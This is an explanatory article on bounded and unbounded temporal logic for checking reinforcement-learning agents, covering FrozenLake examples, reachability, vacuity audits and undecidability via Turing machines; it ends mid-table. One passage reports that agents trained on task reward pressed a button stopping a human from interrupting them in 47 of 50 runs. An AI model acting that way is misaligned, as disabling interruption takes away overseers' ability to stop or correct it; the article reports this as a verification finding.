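# Bounded and unbounded temporal logic for specifying and checking reinforcement-learning agents

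## What does it mean to check a reinforcement-learning agent against a temporal-logic formula?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. A formula such as G ¬hole ("the agent is never in a hole") is true or false of a run of the system. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977. Engineers have since used it and related logics for model checking, in which an algorithm takes a formula and a model of a system and determines whether every possible run of the model satisfies the formula. If not, the algorithm returns a run that violates it.

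Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can read its weights as a list of rules. An engineer can instead write a requirement as a formula and check the trained agent against it, whatever reward the agent was trained on. The formula can also replace the reward during training. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) attributes the interest in this second use to the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures the desired behaviour.

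The formula may concern a fixed number of steps or the whole future. For many neural agents, this determines whether any algorithm can do the check.

### The loop of policy and environment

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The environment is everything the action affects. In each round, the policy picks an action in the current state and the environment moves to a next state. Once training is over and the policy is fixed, the policy and the environment together form the agent-environment system. A path is one infinite sequence of states that this system can produce.

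*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies this loop for policies built from neural networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The policy has no memory and always picks the same action in the same state. The environment is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of possible next states.

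Their running example is a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. An agent crosses a frozen lake of nine tiles, numbered row by row from the top left:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (hole) |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 (hole) | 8 | 9 (goal) |

The ice is slippery, so when the agent chooses a direction, it may move that way or to either side of it, but never backwards. A state is a list of nine numbers with a 1 in the position of the agent's tile and 0 everywhere else, so "the agent is at the goal" becomes the inequality "the ninth number is greater than 0.9". Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with nine inputs, four outputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and each training episode ended at the goal or in a hole.

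The resulting system is drawn for one particular policy. The table lists that policy and the tiles the agent can reach next from each tile, under the usual FrozenLake convention that an agent pushed against the edge stays where it is.

| Tile | Action | Possible next tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 5, 6, 9 |
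| 8 | right | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 | down | 8, 9 |

The actions at tiles 2 and 4 keep the agent from slipping into a hole. At tile 2 the agent heads left, away from the hole at 3. It lands on 1, slips down to 5, or slips up against the edge and stays on 2. Heading down from tile 2 would be a more direct way to the goal, but the agent could then slip sideways into the hole. Since the agent can't reach either hole under this policy, the policy needs no action for tiles 3 and 7.

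Tile 9, the goal, also has successors. Training episodes stop there, but paths are infinite, and one can begin 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. Anyone who wants the goal to be final has to build that into the environment or the formula.

The environment is non-deterministic because the table allows several next states without assigning them probabilities. A claim about all paths must hold for each of these states. This kind of model is suitable when nobody has reliable probabilities. Akintunde and colleagues also examine an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot. They let the pilot respond to certain advisories with any of three accelerations, without assuming how often pilots choose each one.

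A Markov decision process (MDP) has the same states and actions, but each state-action pair has a probability distribution over next states. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which one can calculate the probability of a set of paths. If each of the three directions in FrozenLake has probability 1/3, the agent on tile 1 stays there for ten steps in a row with probability 1 in 59,049. An engineer working with the MDP may accept that risk. The non-deterministic model has no probabilities, so a claim about all paths must also hold on the paths that contain these ten steps.

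### The notation

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single paths. Its formulas combine facts about a state, such as "goal" or "hole", using "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds two path quantifiers, A and E, because many paths may start from the same state. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces these quantifiers with a probability threshold.

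| Notation | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next state | One step from now, the valve is shut |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later state | The car eventually gets to the top of the hill |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later state | The pole always stays up |
| ψ U φ (until) | φ holds at some state, and ψ at every state before it | The agent reads no data until it has logged in |
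| A φ | Every path from here satisfies φ | Whatever the wind does, the drone never touches the ground |
| E φ | At least one path from here satisfies φ | With some run of luck, the robot gets to its charger |
| P≥p [φ] | The paths that satisfy φ have a total probability of at least p | With probability at least 0.99, the robot delivers the parcel |

The car and pole examples come from Yang and colleagues, who translate classic control problems into LTL. Their third translation is F G up, for a pendulum that must swing up and then stay up. Reversing the operators gives G F up, which is also true of a pendulum that keeps falling over and coming back up, because at every moment it will be upright again later.

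"Until" is stricter in temporal logic than in everyday English. An agent that never logs in violates the example in the table, even if it never reads any data, because the formula requires the login to happen.

In CTL each temporal operator comes directly after an A or an E, which makes a formula true or false of a state. The pairs AG, AF, EG and EF therefore behave like single symbols. AG safe means that every state on every path is safe, and EF hole means that some path reaches a hole. AG EF base means that from every state the agent can reach, some path leads back to its base. No LTL formula can express this, because it concerns paths that the agent could take but may never take. CTL, in turn, cannot express the requirement that the pendulum's F G up hold on all paths.

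PCTL compares the probability with a threshold that the engineer picks, which gives a yes-or-no answer. Yang and colleagues instead keep the formula in LTL and compute the probability that a path satisfies it, which they call the satisfaction probability of the policy. A policy is better if this probability is higher, so comparing policies doesn't require a threshold.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

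Researchers use "bounded" for a step limit written into a formula, a logic whose paths are finite, and a search that stops at a certain depth. A result about one need not apply to the others.

The step limit in the formula comes from work on real-time systems, where a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. In *Quantitative temporal reasoning*, Emerson, Mok, Sistla and colleagues (1992) proposed real-time CTL (RTCTL), which adds time limits to the operators of CTL, and a model-checking algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the size of the formula and of the system. For example, the formula AG (α → AF^0..4 β), from the manual for the model checker NuSMV (*Bounded CTL*), means that whenever α happens, β follows within four time units, where a time unit is one step of the system. AF has a limit here but AG has none, so the formula still covers the entire future. Bounded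 CTL, which Akintunde and colleagues derive from RTCTL, puts a limit on every operator. AG^10 safe, for instance, means that every state on every path is safe for ten steps. The horizon of such a formula, k, is the number of steps it can cover.

The use of finite paths comes from planning and business-process modelling, where a plan or procedure ends at some point. Researchers in both fields had long written LTL formulas about finite sequences, often without much attention to how this changes the formulas' meaning. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) worked out the consequences of this reading, called LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf has the same grammar as LTL, but G φ now means that φ holds through the last state, and X φ is false at the last state for any φ because there is no next state.

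Some familiar formulas lose their usual meaning on finite paths. On an infinite path, G F φ requires φ to hold infinitely often, and F G φ requires it to hold permanently from some point on. On a finite path, both require only that φ holds at the last state. If φ means that a pendulum is upright, a path that ends with the pendulum upright satisfies both formulas, whatever happened earlier.

LTLf also does not fix the number of steps in a path. A path may end after three states or three million, and F goal is true of it if any of its states is a goal state. This suits tasks that come in episodes, like the version of FrozenLake the agent trained on, and it also suits language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) adopts finite-path semantics for the safety properties of such agents because it defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions.

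The bounded search comes from hardware verification. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced it as bounded model checking, because the data structures that model checkers then relied on, binary decision diagrams (BDDs), grew too large for big circuits. All paths satisfy a formula exactly when no path satisfies its negation, so the tool can check the formula by searching for a violation. It writes "there is a violation of length k" as a formula of propositional logic and passes it to a solver. Any solution the solver finds describes a violation. If it finds none, the tool increases k and tries again.

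Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit shift register, a circuit that moves its bits along one place at each step. It should feed in a zero every time, so that the register is empty after three steps. They plant an error that makes the circuit feed in a one instead, and check whether the register still eventually becomes empty on all paths. With k = 2, the solver looks for three non-empty states in a row, with a step from the last back to one of the three. It finds the register full of ones, a state that returns to itself for ever.

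The step back is essential because it closes the path into a loop (a lasso), which describes an infinite run with finitely many states. Without the loop, three non-empty states would not rule out an empty fourth state. A violation of "never in a hole" needs no loop because a finite path into a hole is enough to show it.

This procedure limits the search to a bound k but puts no limit on the formula. According to TU Graz's lecture slides *Bounded Model Checking* (2022), the method can prove a system correct only if one knows the maximal value of k, which is the furthest the search would need to go. This value exists for a system with finitely many states. Biere and colleagues show that if any path violates the formula, then some looping path does so with k no greater than the number of states times 2 to the power of the formula's length. That number is often far too large to be useful, and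 the calculation gives no bound for a system whose states are real numbers, like most controllers, because it has infinitely many states.

A limit in the formula and a limit on the search can lead to the same computation but prove different things. Suppose a tool follows every path of FrozenLake for ten steps and finds no hole. This proves AG^10 ¬hole, but for AG ¬hole it only rules out violations in the first ten steps, and the agent could still reach a hole later. A report that a tool "verified the agent up to depth ten" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

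### Verifying, planning and learning

"Checking an agent against a formula" can also refer to three different jobs, which differ in what one knows at the start.

Verification takes a finished policy and a known environment and checks whether the formula holds from every initial state. If it doesn't, the check ideally also returns a path that violates the formula. FrozenLake has a single initial state, but in the aircraft example the initial altitude can be any number in an interval, so the check has to cover infinitely many starting points. Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in general for unbounded reachability (the property that the system at some time visits a state in a given target set), but that one exists for bounded CTL.

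Planning means computing the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula in a known MDP. If the MDP is finite, standard algorithms can do this even for unbounded LTL formulas, so the problem is solvable without a bound. Adding a bound changes which policy is best. An agent that must reach the goal within k steps may do better to take a risk when it has two steps left and to play safe on the same tile when it has fifty, so it has to track how many steps remain. Unbounded formulas can also require memory. An agent that must visit one place and then another needs to know whether it has already visited the first, and Yang and colleagues therefore allow policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions.

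Unlike a planner, a learning algorithm doesn't know the transition probabilities. The agent can only act, observe where it lands, and sometimes return to the start, and the algorithm must choose a policy after a finite number of these observations. The observations may be unrepresentative, so the algorithm can't be expected to find the best policy every time. The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that, for any ε and δ the user chooses, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm can give this guarantee in every finite MDP only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a path satisfies the formula. Without further knowledge of the environment, no learning algorithm can therefore give the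 guarantee for an unbounded goal such as F goal, even though a planner can handle it exactly.

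## What can "reach the target state" say, and what can it not?

"The agent reaches the goal" can mean that the agent may get there, must get there, or gets there with probability 1. The requirement can also include a deadline. On the nine-tile frozen lake, the policy in the table above satisfies some of these readings and violates others. All of them leave out things an engineer usually cares about, such as what happens on the way.

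### One policy, several readings

EF goal means that at least one path reaches the goal. It is true on the lake, because the path 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 gets there in four steps. No path is shorter, so EF^k goal (some path reaches the goal within k steps) is true exactly when k is at least 4. An engineer learns little about the policy from this, since an agent that picked its directions at random would also satisfy EF goal. EF is more useful for finding faults. If EF hole is true, the engineer can use the path that makes it true to see how the agent falls in.

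AF goal means that every path reaches the goal. It is false because the agent can slip against the edge on tile 1 at every step and so never leave it. Retraining wouldn't help because tile 1 is a corner, and whichever direction the agent chooses there, at least one of its three possible moves runs into an edge. AF goal is therefore false for every policy on this lake, and AF^k goal is false for every k.

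If each of the three moves again has probability 1/3, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. From every tile the agent can visit, some sequence of at most four moves leads to the goal, and its probability is at least 1/81. The chance of missing the goal for 4n steps is therefore at most (80/81)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The path that stays on tile 1 for ever still exists, but its probability is zero. Any other non-zero slip probabilities would give the same result, because the argument depends only on which moves are possible. With a deadline of k steps, the probability stays below 1, because the agent can spend all k steps against the edge.

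AG EF goal means that the agent can still reach the goal from every state it can get into. On the lake, both this and the stronger AG EF^4 goal are true. In a finite Markov chain, AG EF goal holds exactly when the agent visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1. An engineer who believes that every modelled move has some fixed non-zero probability, but doesn't know the values, can therefore test for this by checking AG EF goal.

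An agent that reaches the goal may not stay there. On tile 9, the policy chooses down. Two of the three possible moves leave the agent where it is, and the third takes it back to tile 8. The chance of staying for n steps is (2/3)^n, so F G goal ("from some point on, the agent is always at the goal") has probability 0. No other policy does better, because every action from this corner can push the agent off the tile. But G F goal ("the agent returns to the goal again and again") has probability 1.

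| Property of a path | True of some path? | True of every path? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | yes | no | 1 |
| F^k goal, for k of 4 or more | yes | no | between 0 and 1 |
| G ¬hole | yes | yes | 1 |
| ¬hole U goal | yes | no | 1 |
| F G goal | yes | no | 0 |
| G F goal | yes | no | 1 |

Five of the six rows have the same "yes, no" pattern, but their probabilities range from 0 to 1. So an engineer who knows only that some path satisfies a formula and another violates it cannot tell how often the agent will satisfy it.

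Akintunde and colleagues chose a stricter reading than any of these for their own FrozenLake specification. Their formula requires that on every path the agent avoid the holes and be on the goal tile at exactly step k, so an agent that reaches the goal early but has slipped off by step k violates it.

### What reachability leaves out

F goal is true of any path that reaches the goal, whether it takes ten steps or ten million. It is true even if the path goes through a hole first, provided the environment lets the agent climb out. The table gives formulas for the most common additions. In the right-hand column, k and m are step limits that the engineer picks.

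| Requirement | Without a limit | With step limits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm on the way (reach-avoid) | ¬hole U goal | ¬hole U^k goal |
| Arrive and stay | F G goal | F^k G^m goal |
| Keep coming back (recurrence) | G F base | G^m F^k base |
| Do things in order | F (coffee ∧ F office) | F^k (coffee ∧ F^m office) |
| Respond to a trigger | G (alarm → F stop) | G^m (alarm → F^k stop) |
| Meet a deadline | none | F^k goal |
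| Keep the cost down | F (goal ∧ spent < 20) | F^k (goal ∧ spent < 20) |

Similar formulas can allow different behaviour. The formula ¬hole U goal forbids holes only until the agent reaches the goal. For a FrozenLake task, Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses F goal ∧ G ¬hole, which also forbids them afterwards. The formula F (coffee ∧ F office) requires the agent to visit the office after getting coffee, but it also allows an earlier visit without coffee. Adding ¬office U coffee rules out that earlier visit.

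Some requirements combine an unlimited "always" with a short look ahead. One of Bacchiani's examples is a water tank whose controller should not flip a valve back and forth. The formula G ((open ∧ X closed) → (X X closed ∧ X X X closed)) means that whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for at least two more steps. Checking one closure takes three steps, although the requirement applies for ever.

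The cost row works only if the state includes a running total, here called "spent". Even then, the formula only limits the total for each path and expresses no preference for a lower total among paths below the limit. Reinforcement learning usually expresses such a preference by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that discounting changes the objective. A path that first reaches the target at step k is worth γ^k under discounting, but 1 under reachability, regardless of k.

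The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose one route always reaches the goal after 20 steps, and another reaches it after 2 steps with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth about 0.12 and the risky one about 0.41, so an agent trained on the discounted reward takes the risky route, while one that maximises the probability of F goal takes the safe route. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alur and others that no general translation from reachability into discounted reward preserves the best policies, or even the nearly best ones.

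### Requirements that only LTL or only CTL can express

An LTL formula holds of a system when all the system's paths satisfy it. Removing paths therefore can't make a true LTL formula false, but it can make AG EF goal false. Suppose the agent on the lake can only stay on tile 1, so that its only path is 1, 1, 1 and so on. The original system already had this path, so every LTL formula that was true of the original system is still true. AG EF goal was also true of the original system, but it is now false because the agent can't get to the goal. So no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF goal.

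In the other direction, CTL has no equivalent of F G p. The obvious candidate, AF AG p, puts an A in front of each operator but means something different. Lecture notes from Saarland University show the difference with a three-state system. In s0, p is true, and the system can stay there or move to s1. In s1, p is false, and the system moves to s2, where p is true forever.

Every path satisfies F G p, because it either stays in s0 forever, where p is true, or passes through s1 once and ends up in s2. But AF AG p is false, because it requires every path to reach a state from which p always holds on every path. The path that stays in s0 forever never reaches such a state, because the move to s1 remains possible at every step.

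This counterexample rules out only one candidate, and an equivalent CTL formula might look different. In his Cambridge lecture slides, Mike Gordon calls the proof that LTL can't express AG EF p easy and the proof that CTL can't express F G p "tricky". The usual proof constructs two systems for every length n, one in which all paths satisfy F G p and one in which some path violates it. An induction then shows that no CTL formula of length n or less distinguishes the two. Both kinds of requirement can be expressed in CTL*, a larger logic that drops the rule that every temporal operator must follow an A or an E.

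Kfoury (2018) writes in *Model-Checking* that LTL can't express possibility and CTL can't express fairness. Fairness is the assumption that a move that is possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often. For example, if the agent is on tile 1 infinitely often, it sometimes slips to tile 2. On the lake, every path that is fair for all moves reaches the goal. So an engineer can write "if the path is fair, then F goal" in LTL, which is true of all paths, without assigning probabilities.

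Step limits remove half of this difference. If the first H steps of a path always determine whether it satisfies an LTL formula, CTL can express "all paths satisfy it" by working through the possible labels one step at a time, with an AX for each step. Even with a limit, LTL cannot express possibility, such as EF^4 goal, which describes what the agent could do. An engineer who chooses bounded CTL over bounded LTL therefore loses no expressive power, but may need very long formulas.

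### Which violations show after finitely many steps

G ¬hole is a safety property because any violation occurs within a finite part of the path. Once the agent enters a hole, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. F goal is a liveness property because no finite part of a path can violate it. After a thousand steps on tile 1, the agent may still reach the goal at step 1,005. *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes that a monitor attached to a running system can therefore check safety properties, but nobody can conclude from a finite observation that the system has violated a liveness property.

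Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬hole U goal is equivalent to the safety property "no hole before the goal" together with the liveness property F goal. A path can violate the formula by entering a hole before the goal, which is detectable as soon as it happens, or by continuing forever without reaching either, which is not detectable after any finite number of steps.

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli proposed a finer classification in 1987. One can picture it with a lamp that turns green or red after every step, depending only on the path so far. For F goal, the lamp is green once the agent has visited the goal. For G F base, it is green whenever the agent is at its base. The examples in the table follow Yang and colleagues' list.

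| Class | A path satisfies the property if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | the first H steps settle it, for some fixed H | a ∧ X a |
| Guarantee | the lamp is green at least once | F a |
| Safety | the lamp is green after every step | G a |
| Obligation | it satisfies a logical combination of guarantee and safety properties | F a ∧ G b |
| Recurrence | the lamp is green infinitely often | G F a |
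| Persistence | the lamp is red only finitely often | F G a |
| Reactivity | it satisfies a logical combination of recurrence and persistence properties | G F a ∧ F G b |

The term "guarantee" is unrelated to the PAC guarantees of learning theory, and it also differs from liveness. ¬hole U goal is a guarantee property because a finite path to the goal is enough to establish it, but it isn't a liveness property because falling into a hole before reaching the goal violates it. G F base is a liveness property, but no finite number of visits establishes it, so it isn't a guarantee property. The table stops at reactivity because every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, a known result that *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) restates.

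The finitary properties are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety properties. If a property is both, every path reaches a step at which its truth value is settled, because a finite prefix is enough to confirm a guarantee property that holds or refute a safety property that fails. The finite label sequences that don't yet settle the truth value form a tree. A formula mentions only finitely many labels, so each sequence can be extended by one step in only finitely many ways. If the tree were infinite, then by König's lemma it would contain an infinite branch, which would be a path that never gets settled. The tree is therefore finite, and its depth gives the H that the definition requires. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the finitary properties are also exactly those that can be written with X as the only temporal operator.

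Adding a deadline makes F goal finitary. If the agent has not visited the goal after k steps, F^k goal is false, whatever happens later. On the lake, four steps spent on tile 1 refute F^4 goal, but no finite number of steps refutes F goal. F^k abbreviates a chain of X operators. Yang and colleagues observe that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms in plain LTL. Finitary formulas are the only ones for which a learning algorithm can give a PAC guarantee in every environment.

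Adding a step bound k changes what a formula means, and whether the formula becomes stronger or weaker depends on the operator. F^k goal is stronger than F goal, because an agent that arrives one step late counts as a failure. A proof of AF^k goal therefore also proves AF goal, but if the check fails, the agent may still arrive later. G^k ¬hole is weaker than G ¬hole, because it doesn't cover the steps after k. It may also leave out the current state, since Akintunde and colleagues start counting at the next one. By their definition, AG^k ¬hole can be true of an agent that starts in a hole, provided it leaves the hole in its first step.

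When a formula combines both operators, its bounded and unbounded versions may not imply each other in either direction. An agent that stays at its base long enough and then leaves for good satisfies G^m F^k base but violates G F base. An agent that keeps returning forever, but always a little later than k allows, satisfies G F base but violates G^m F^k base.

Sometimes an agent always reaches its target, but no single deadline works for every starting point. Imagine a vehicle that starts at an arbitrary distance from its base and drives one metre closer at every step. It always arrives, so AF base is true. But AF^k base is false for every k, because a vehicle that starts more than k metres away arrives too late. F base lets the arrival time depend on the starting point, while F^k base requires the engineer to know beforehand one number that works for all starting points.

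### Putting the history into the state

Reachability means visiting some state in a given set, and the engineer decides what a state contains. If states include a record of what has happened so far, "reach a state in this set" can express far more.

An automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, can keep this record by reading the labels of each environment state the agent visits and updating its own state. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction for formulas on finite paths, which translates the formula into an automaton and pairs each environment state with each automaton state. Each state of the resulting product MDP records where the agent is and how far it has got with the task.

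One of their examples is a warehouse robot that must first pick up a box and then deliver it. Suppose the warehouse is a corridor of three cells, with the shelf on the left, the robot's starting point in the middle and the delivery point on the right. The formula is F (shelf ∧ F delivery), and the automaton has three states:

- q0: the robot hasn't picked up the box. A visit to the shelf changes the state to q1.
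- q1: the robot has the box. A visit to the delivery point changes the state to q2.
- q2: the task is done. This is the accepting state, and the automaton stays in it.

A successful run is (middle, q0), (left, q1), (middle, q1), (right, q2). In the middle cell, the robot has to go left the first time and right the second. A policy that sees only the cell and always picks the same action there can't do this. If the robot always goes left from the middle, it shuttles between the middle and the shelf forever, and if it always goes right, it arrives without the box. In the product, (middle, q0) and (middle, q1) are different states, so a policy without memory of its own can choose a different action in each. The two-stage task has become "reach a state whose second part is q2". The corridor's three cells have become only nine pairs, but the automaton for a long formula can be very large.

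Whether an agent meets a deadline also depends on its history. For F^k goal, the automaton is a counter that runs from 0 to k, and the agent must reach the goal before the counter runs out. The path satisfies a formula such as G ¬hole from the start, so "reach an accepting state" would be true before the agent had moved. The agent must instead be in an accepting state when the episode ends, so the construction must identify when that happens.

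In a finite MDP, maximizing the probability of satisfying a formula over infinite paths reduces to a reachability problem, even for a formula like G F goal, which no single visit can establish. Palasamudram and colleagues describe the reduction, which goes back to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995). The first step is to form the product of the MDP with an automaton for the formula. The second is to find the winning set, which contains all product states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching this set.

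The reduction works because, with probability 1, a path through a finite MDP eventually stays within some set of states and visits each of them infinitely often. Once it does, the earlier part of the path no longer affects whether the automaton accepts.

Suppose a boat has to reach a dock and stay there (F G dock). Its best manoeuvre takes it to the dock with probability 0.7 and strands it permanently on a sandbank with probability 0.3. Once docked, it can stay there indefinitely. The winning set contains only the dock, and the highest probability of satisfying the formula is 0.7. On the frozen lake, the winning set for F G goal is empty because the agent can't hold its position on tile 9. The winning set for G F goal includes all seven tiles without a hole, so the agent starts inside it.

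The winning set depends only on which transitions are possible, so fast graph algorithms can compute it without knowing the probabilities. This is why Palasamudram and colleagues treat reachability as the core problem for all LTL objectives in MDPs. The reduction to reachability assumes finitely many states, but the environment of a neural agent that observes real numbers usually has infinitely many.

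### Limits that no horizon removes

A formula refers to the environment only through labels such as "hole" and "goal". If the engineer forgets to label tile 7 as a hole, G ¬hole is true of an agent that sits in tile 7 forever, and checking over a longer horizon doesn't change that. In most published work on logic and reinforcement learning, separate code assigns the labels. Olivieri and colleagues object that this code is a black box, is prone to errors, and makes the formula harder to interpret.

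They propose writing the conditions into the formula itself. In their warehouse example, "the robot is at the right object" becomes (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², together with conditions on the object's identity number and weight, and a general-purpose solver evaluates it. A reader can then see what the label means, but the solver must support the kind of arithmetic involved. Akintunde and colleagues also write their conditions as formulas over the state, but they allow only linear inequalities, so they would have to approximate the circle with a polygon. In both cases the condition can only use quantities that the model contains, so if the model has no variable for a person standing in the corridor, a formula cannot require the robot to avoid that person.

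LTL also cannot require that an agent's visible actions reveal nothing about the confidential data it handles, because this requirement compares paths. Two paths that differ only in the data must look the same from outside. Suppose one path has secret 0 and visible action a, and another has secret 1 and visible action b. A system that can produce only one of these paths reveals nothing, since its visible action is always the same. A formula expressing the requirement would have to accept both single-path systems, so it would have to be true of both paths. It would then also accept a system that can produce either path, and that system reveals the secret to anyone who sees the action.

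Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, because it is a property of a set of paths rather than of each path. CTL's quantifiers A and E don't help, because a CTL formula can't compare one path with another. An engineer can often get around this by treating two copies of the system, run side by side, as one system in which "both copies show the same action" is an ordinary label. The check then has to cover all pairs of paths.

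A formula can also hold vacuously, which means that it is true because its triggering condition never occurs. On the frozen lake, G (hole → F rescued) holds on every path because the agent never falls into a hole, so the result doesn't show whether rescue would follow a fall. Vacuous truth is more likely with a short horizon, since the triggering condition may be possible only after the last step that the formula covers.

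Bacchiani audited trained agents for this problem. His main example is a larger, non-slippery FrozenLake with two special tiles, "act" and "reset", and the formula F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset). Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One visits act and later reset, and the other avoids act. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward.

To tell the two routes apart, the audit replaces "reset" with "false" in the formula, which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The route that avoids act still satisfies the changed formula, so it didn't rely on the reset, but the other route violates it. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful paths that still satisfy the changed formula. Bacchiani compares this score with the lowest score any successful policy could achieve in the same environment, and with the scores of other trained policies that do about equally well on both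 the formula and the task.

He trained agents on FrozenLake, with 50 runs for each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a single reward at the end for satisfying the formula, and a shaped reward that also rewards progress towards satisfying it. FrozenLake has a successful policy with a score of zero, so an agent can succeed without making the clause vacuous. Even so, policies trained with the reward at the end scored on average 0.24 higher than comparable policies (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.33), while those trained with the shaped reward scored 0.17 lower. For the task reward, the interval for the difference included zero.

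In other environments, the layout determined whether a clause had any effect. In a taxi task with a maintenance rule, every trained agent avoided the situation that triggers the rule, so the rule was vacuous whatever the reward. In an office task, agents could detour around the fragile decorations without any disadvantage, which made the clause protecting the decorations irrelevant. But in the water tank, the controller had to switch the valve, and the agents trained on the formula exercised the switching clauses on all their successful paths.

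Sometimes the audit found an outright failure before the question of vacuity arose. One task, from a set of safety test environments, has a button that stops a human from interrupting the agent. Agents trained on the task reward pressed it in 47 of 50 runs, while agents trained on the formula never did. In two larger grid tasks, only the shaped reward produced policies that satisfied the formula, and it did so in all 28 runs on one grid and all 11 on the other.

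Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining, and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the original formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the two trained policies may then come from which optimal policy the algorithm happened to find. He also examined 173 published specifications with 4,526 places where a formula could be weakened, and only 631 of these passed a basic check for a meaningful change.

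A better experiment can measure the influence of training. Bacchiani trained one group of agents to visit the act tile and another to avoid it. Both groups learned their objectives in every run, and their behaviour differed far more than chance would explain.

The evidence is narrow because the environments are small enough for exact calculation, the learning algorithm stores its values in a table instead of a neural network, and the finding that the reward affects vacuity rests on a single FrozenLake task. A high vacuity score isn't necessarily a defect. An agent that avoids the trigger, act, still obeys the rule about resets, and avoiding it may be the most sensible choice. The score matters if the trigger could occur in use for reasons outside the agent's control, because the agent has never shown that it would carry out the reset. Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force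 the trigger.

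## Why can no algorithm decide whether every neural agent eventually reaches its target?

A verification problem is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers yes or no in finite time for every system and formula in the problem's scope. Akintunde and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for systems with a ReLU agent and formulas of the form AF α, which require every path to reach a state where α holds. The result holds even if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has exactly one possible next state. It also holds if the system has a single initial state and α is a single linear inequality.

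No algorithm can decide this for every neural agent because an agent-environment system can run any computer program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. D runs forever if P would halt, and halts if P would run forever. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it didn't halt, so H can't exist. Akintunde and colleagues turn any program into an agent-environment system that reaches its target exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether each of these systems reaches its target could therefore also decide whether each program halts.

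Their theorem is about AF, as is the proof sketch in an earlier conference paper by Akintunde and colleagues, but the proof in the 2021 article uses an EF formula. The difference does not affect the result, because a deterministic system with one initial state has only one path, so "every path" and "some path" mean the same thing.

### Storing a tape in two numbers

The proof represents programs as Turing machines. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and a head that sits on one cell of an endless tape. At each step, a rule for the current internal state and the symbol under the head gives the symbol to write, the next internal state, and the direction in which the head moves one cell. The machine halts when it enters an accepting state.

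The machines in the proof use the symbols 0, 1 and 2, where 0 means a blank cell. Four numbers describe everything about such a machine at a given moment, and together they form one environment state:

- the number of the machine's internal state
- a decimal fraction whose digits are the cells to the left of the head, nearest first
- the symbol under the head
- a decimal fraction whose digits are the cells to the right of the head, nearest first

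The endless blank part of the tape needs no extra digits, since 0.12 and 0.12000… are the same number. The accepting state has the highest number, so "the machine has halted" becomes the inequality "the first number is greater than the number of internal states minus 1".

Suppose the tape contains 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, the head is on the third cell, and the machine is in state 3. The rule for state 3 and symbol 1 is to write a 2, enter state 5 and move right. The cell the head leaves becomes the nearest cell on the left, so its new symbol becomes the first digit of the left fraction. Adding the symbol to the old fraction and multiplying by 0.1 gives (2 + 0.21) × 0.1 = 0.221. The first digit of the right fraction is removed by multiplying by 10, which gives 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, and subtracting the integer part, which leaves 0.2. The integer part, 1, is the symbol now under the head.

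If the rule for state 5 and symbol 1 is to write a 0, enter state 4 and move left, the two fractions swap roles. The left fraction gives 0.221 × 10 = 2.21, so a 2 is under the head and 0.21 remains. The right fraction becomes (0 + 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.02.

| | Internal state | Left of head | Under head | Right of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.12 |
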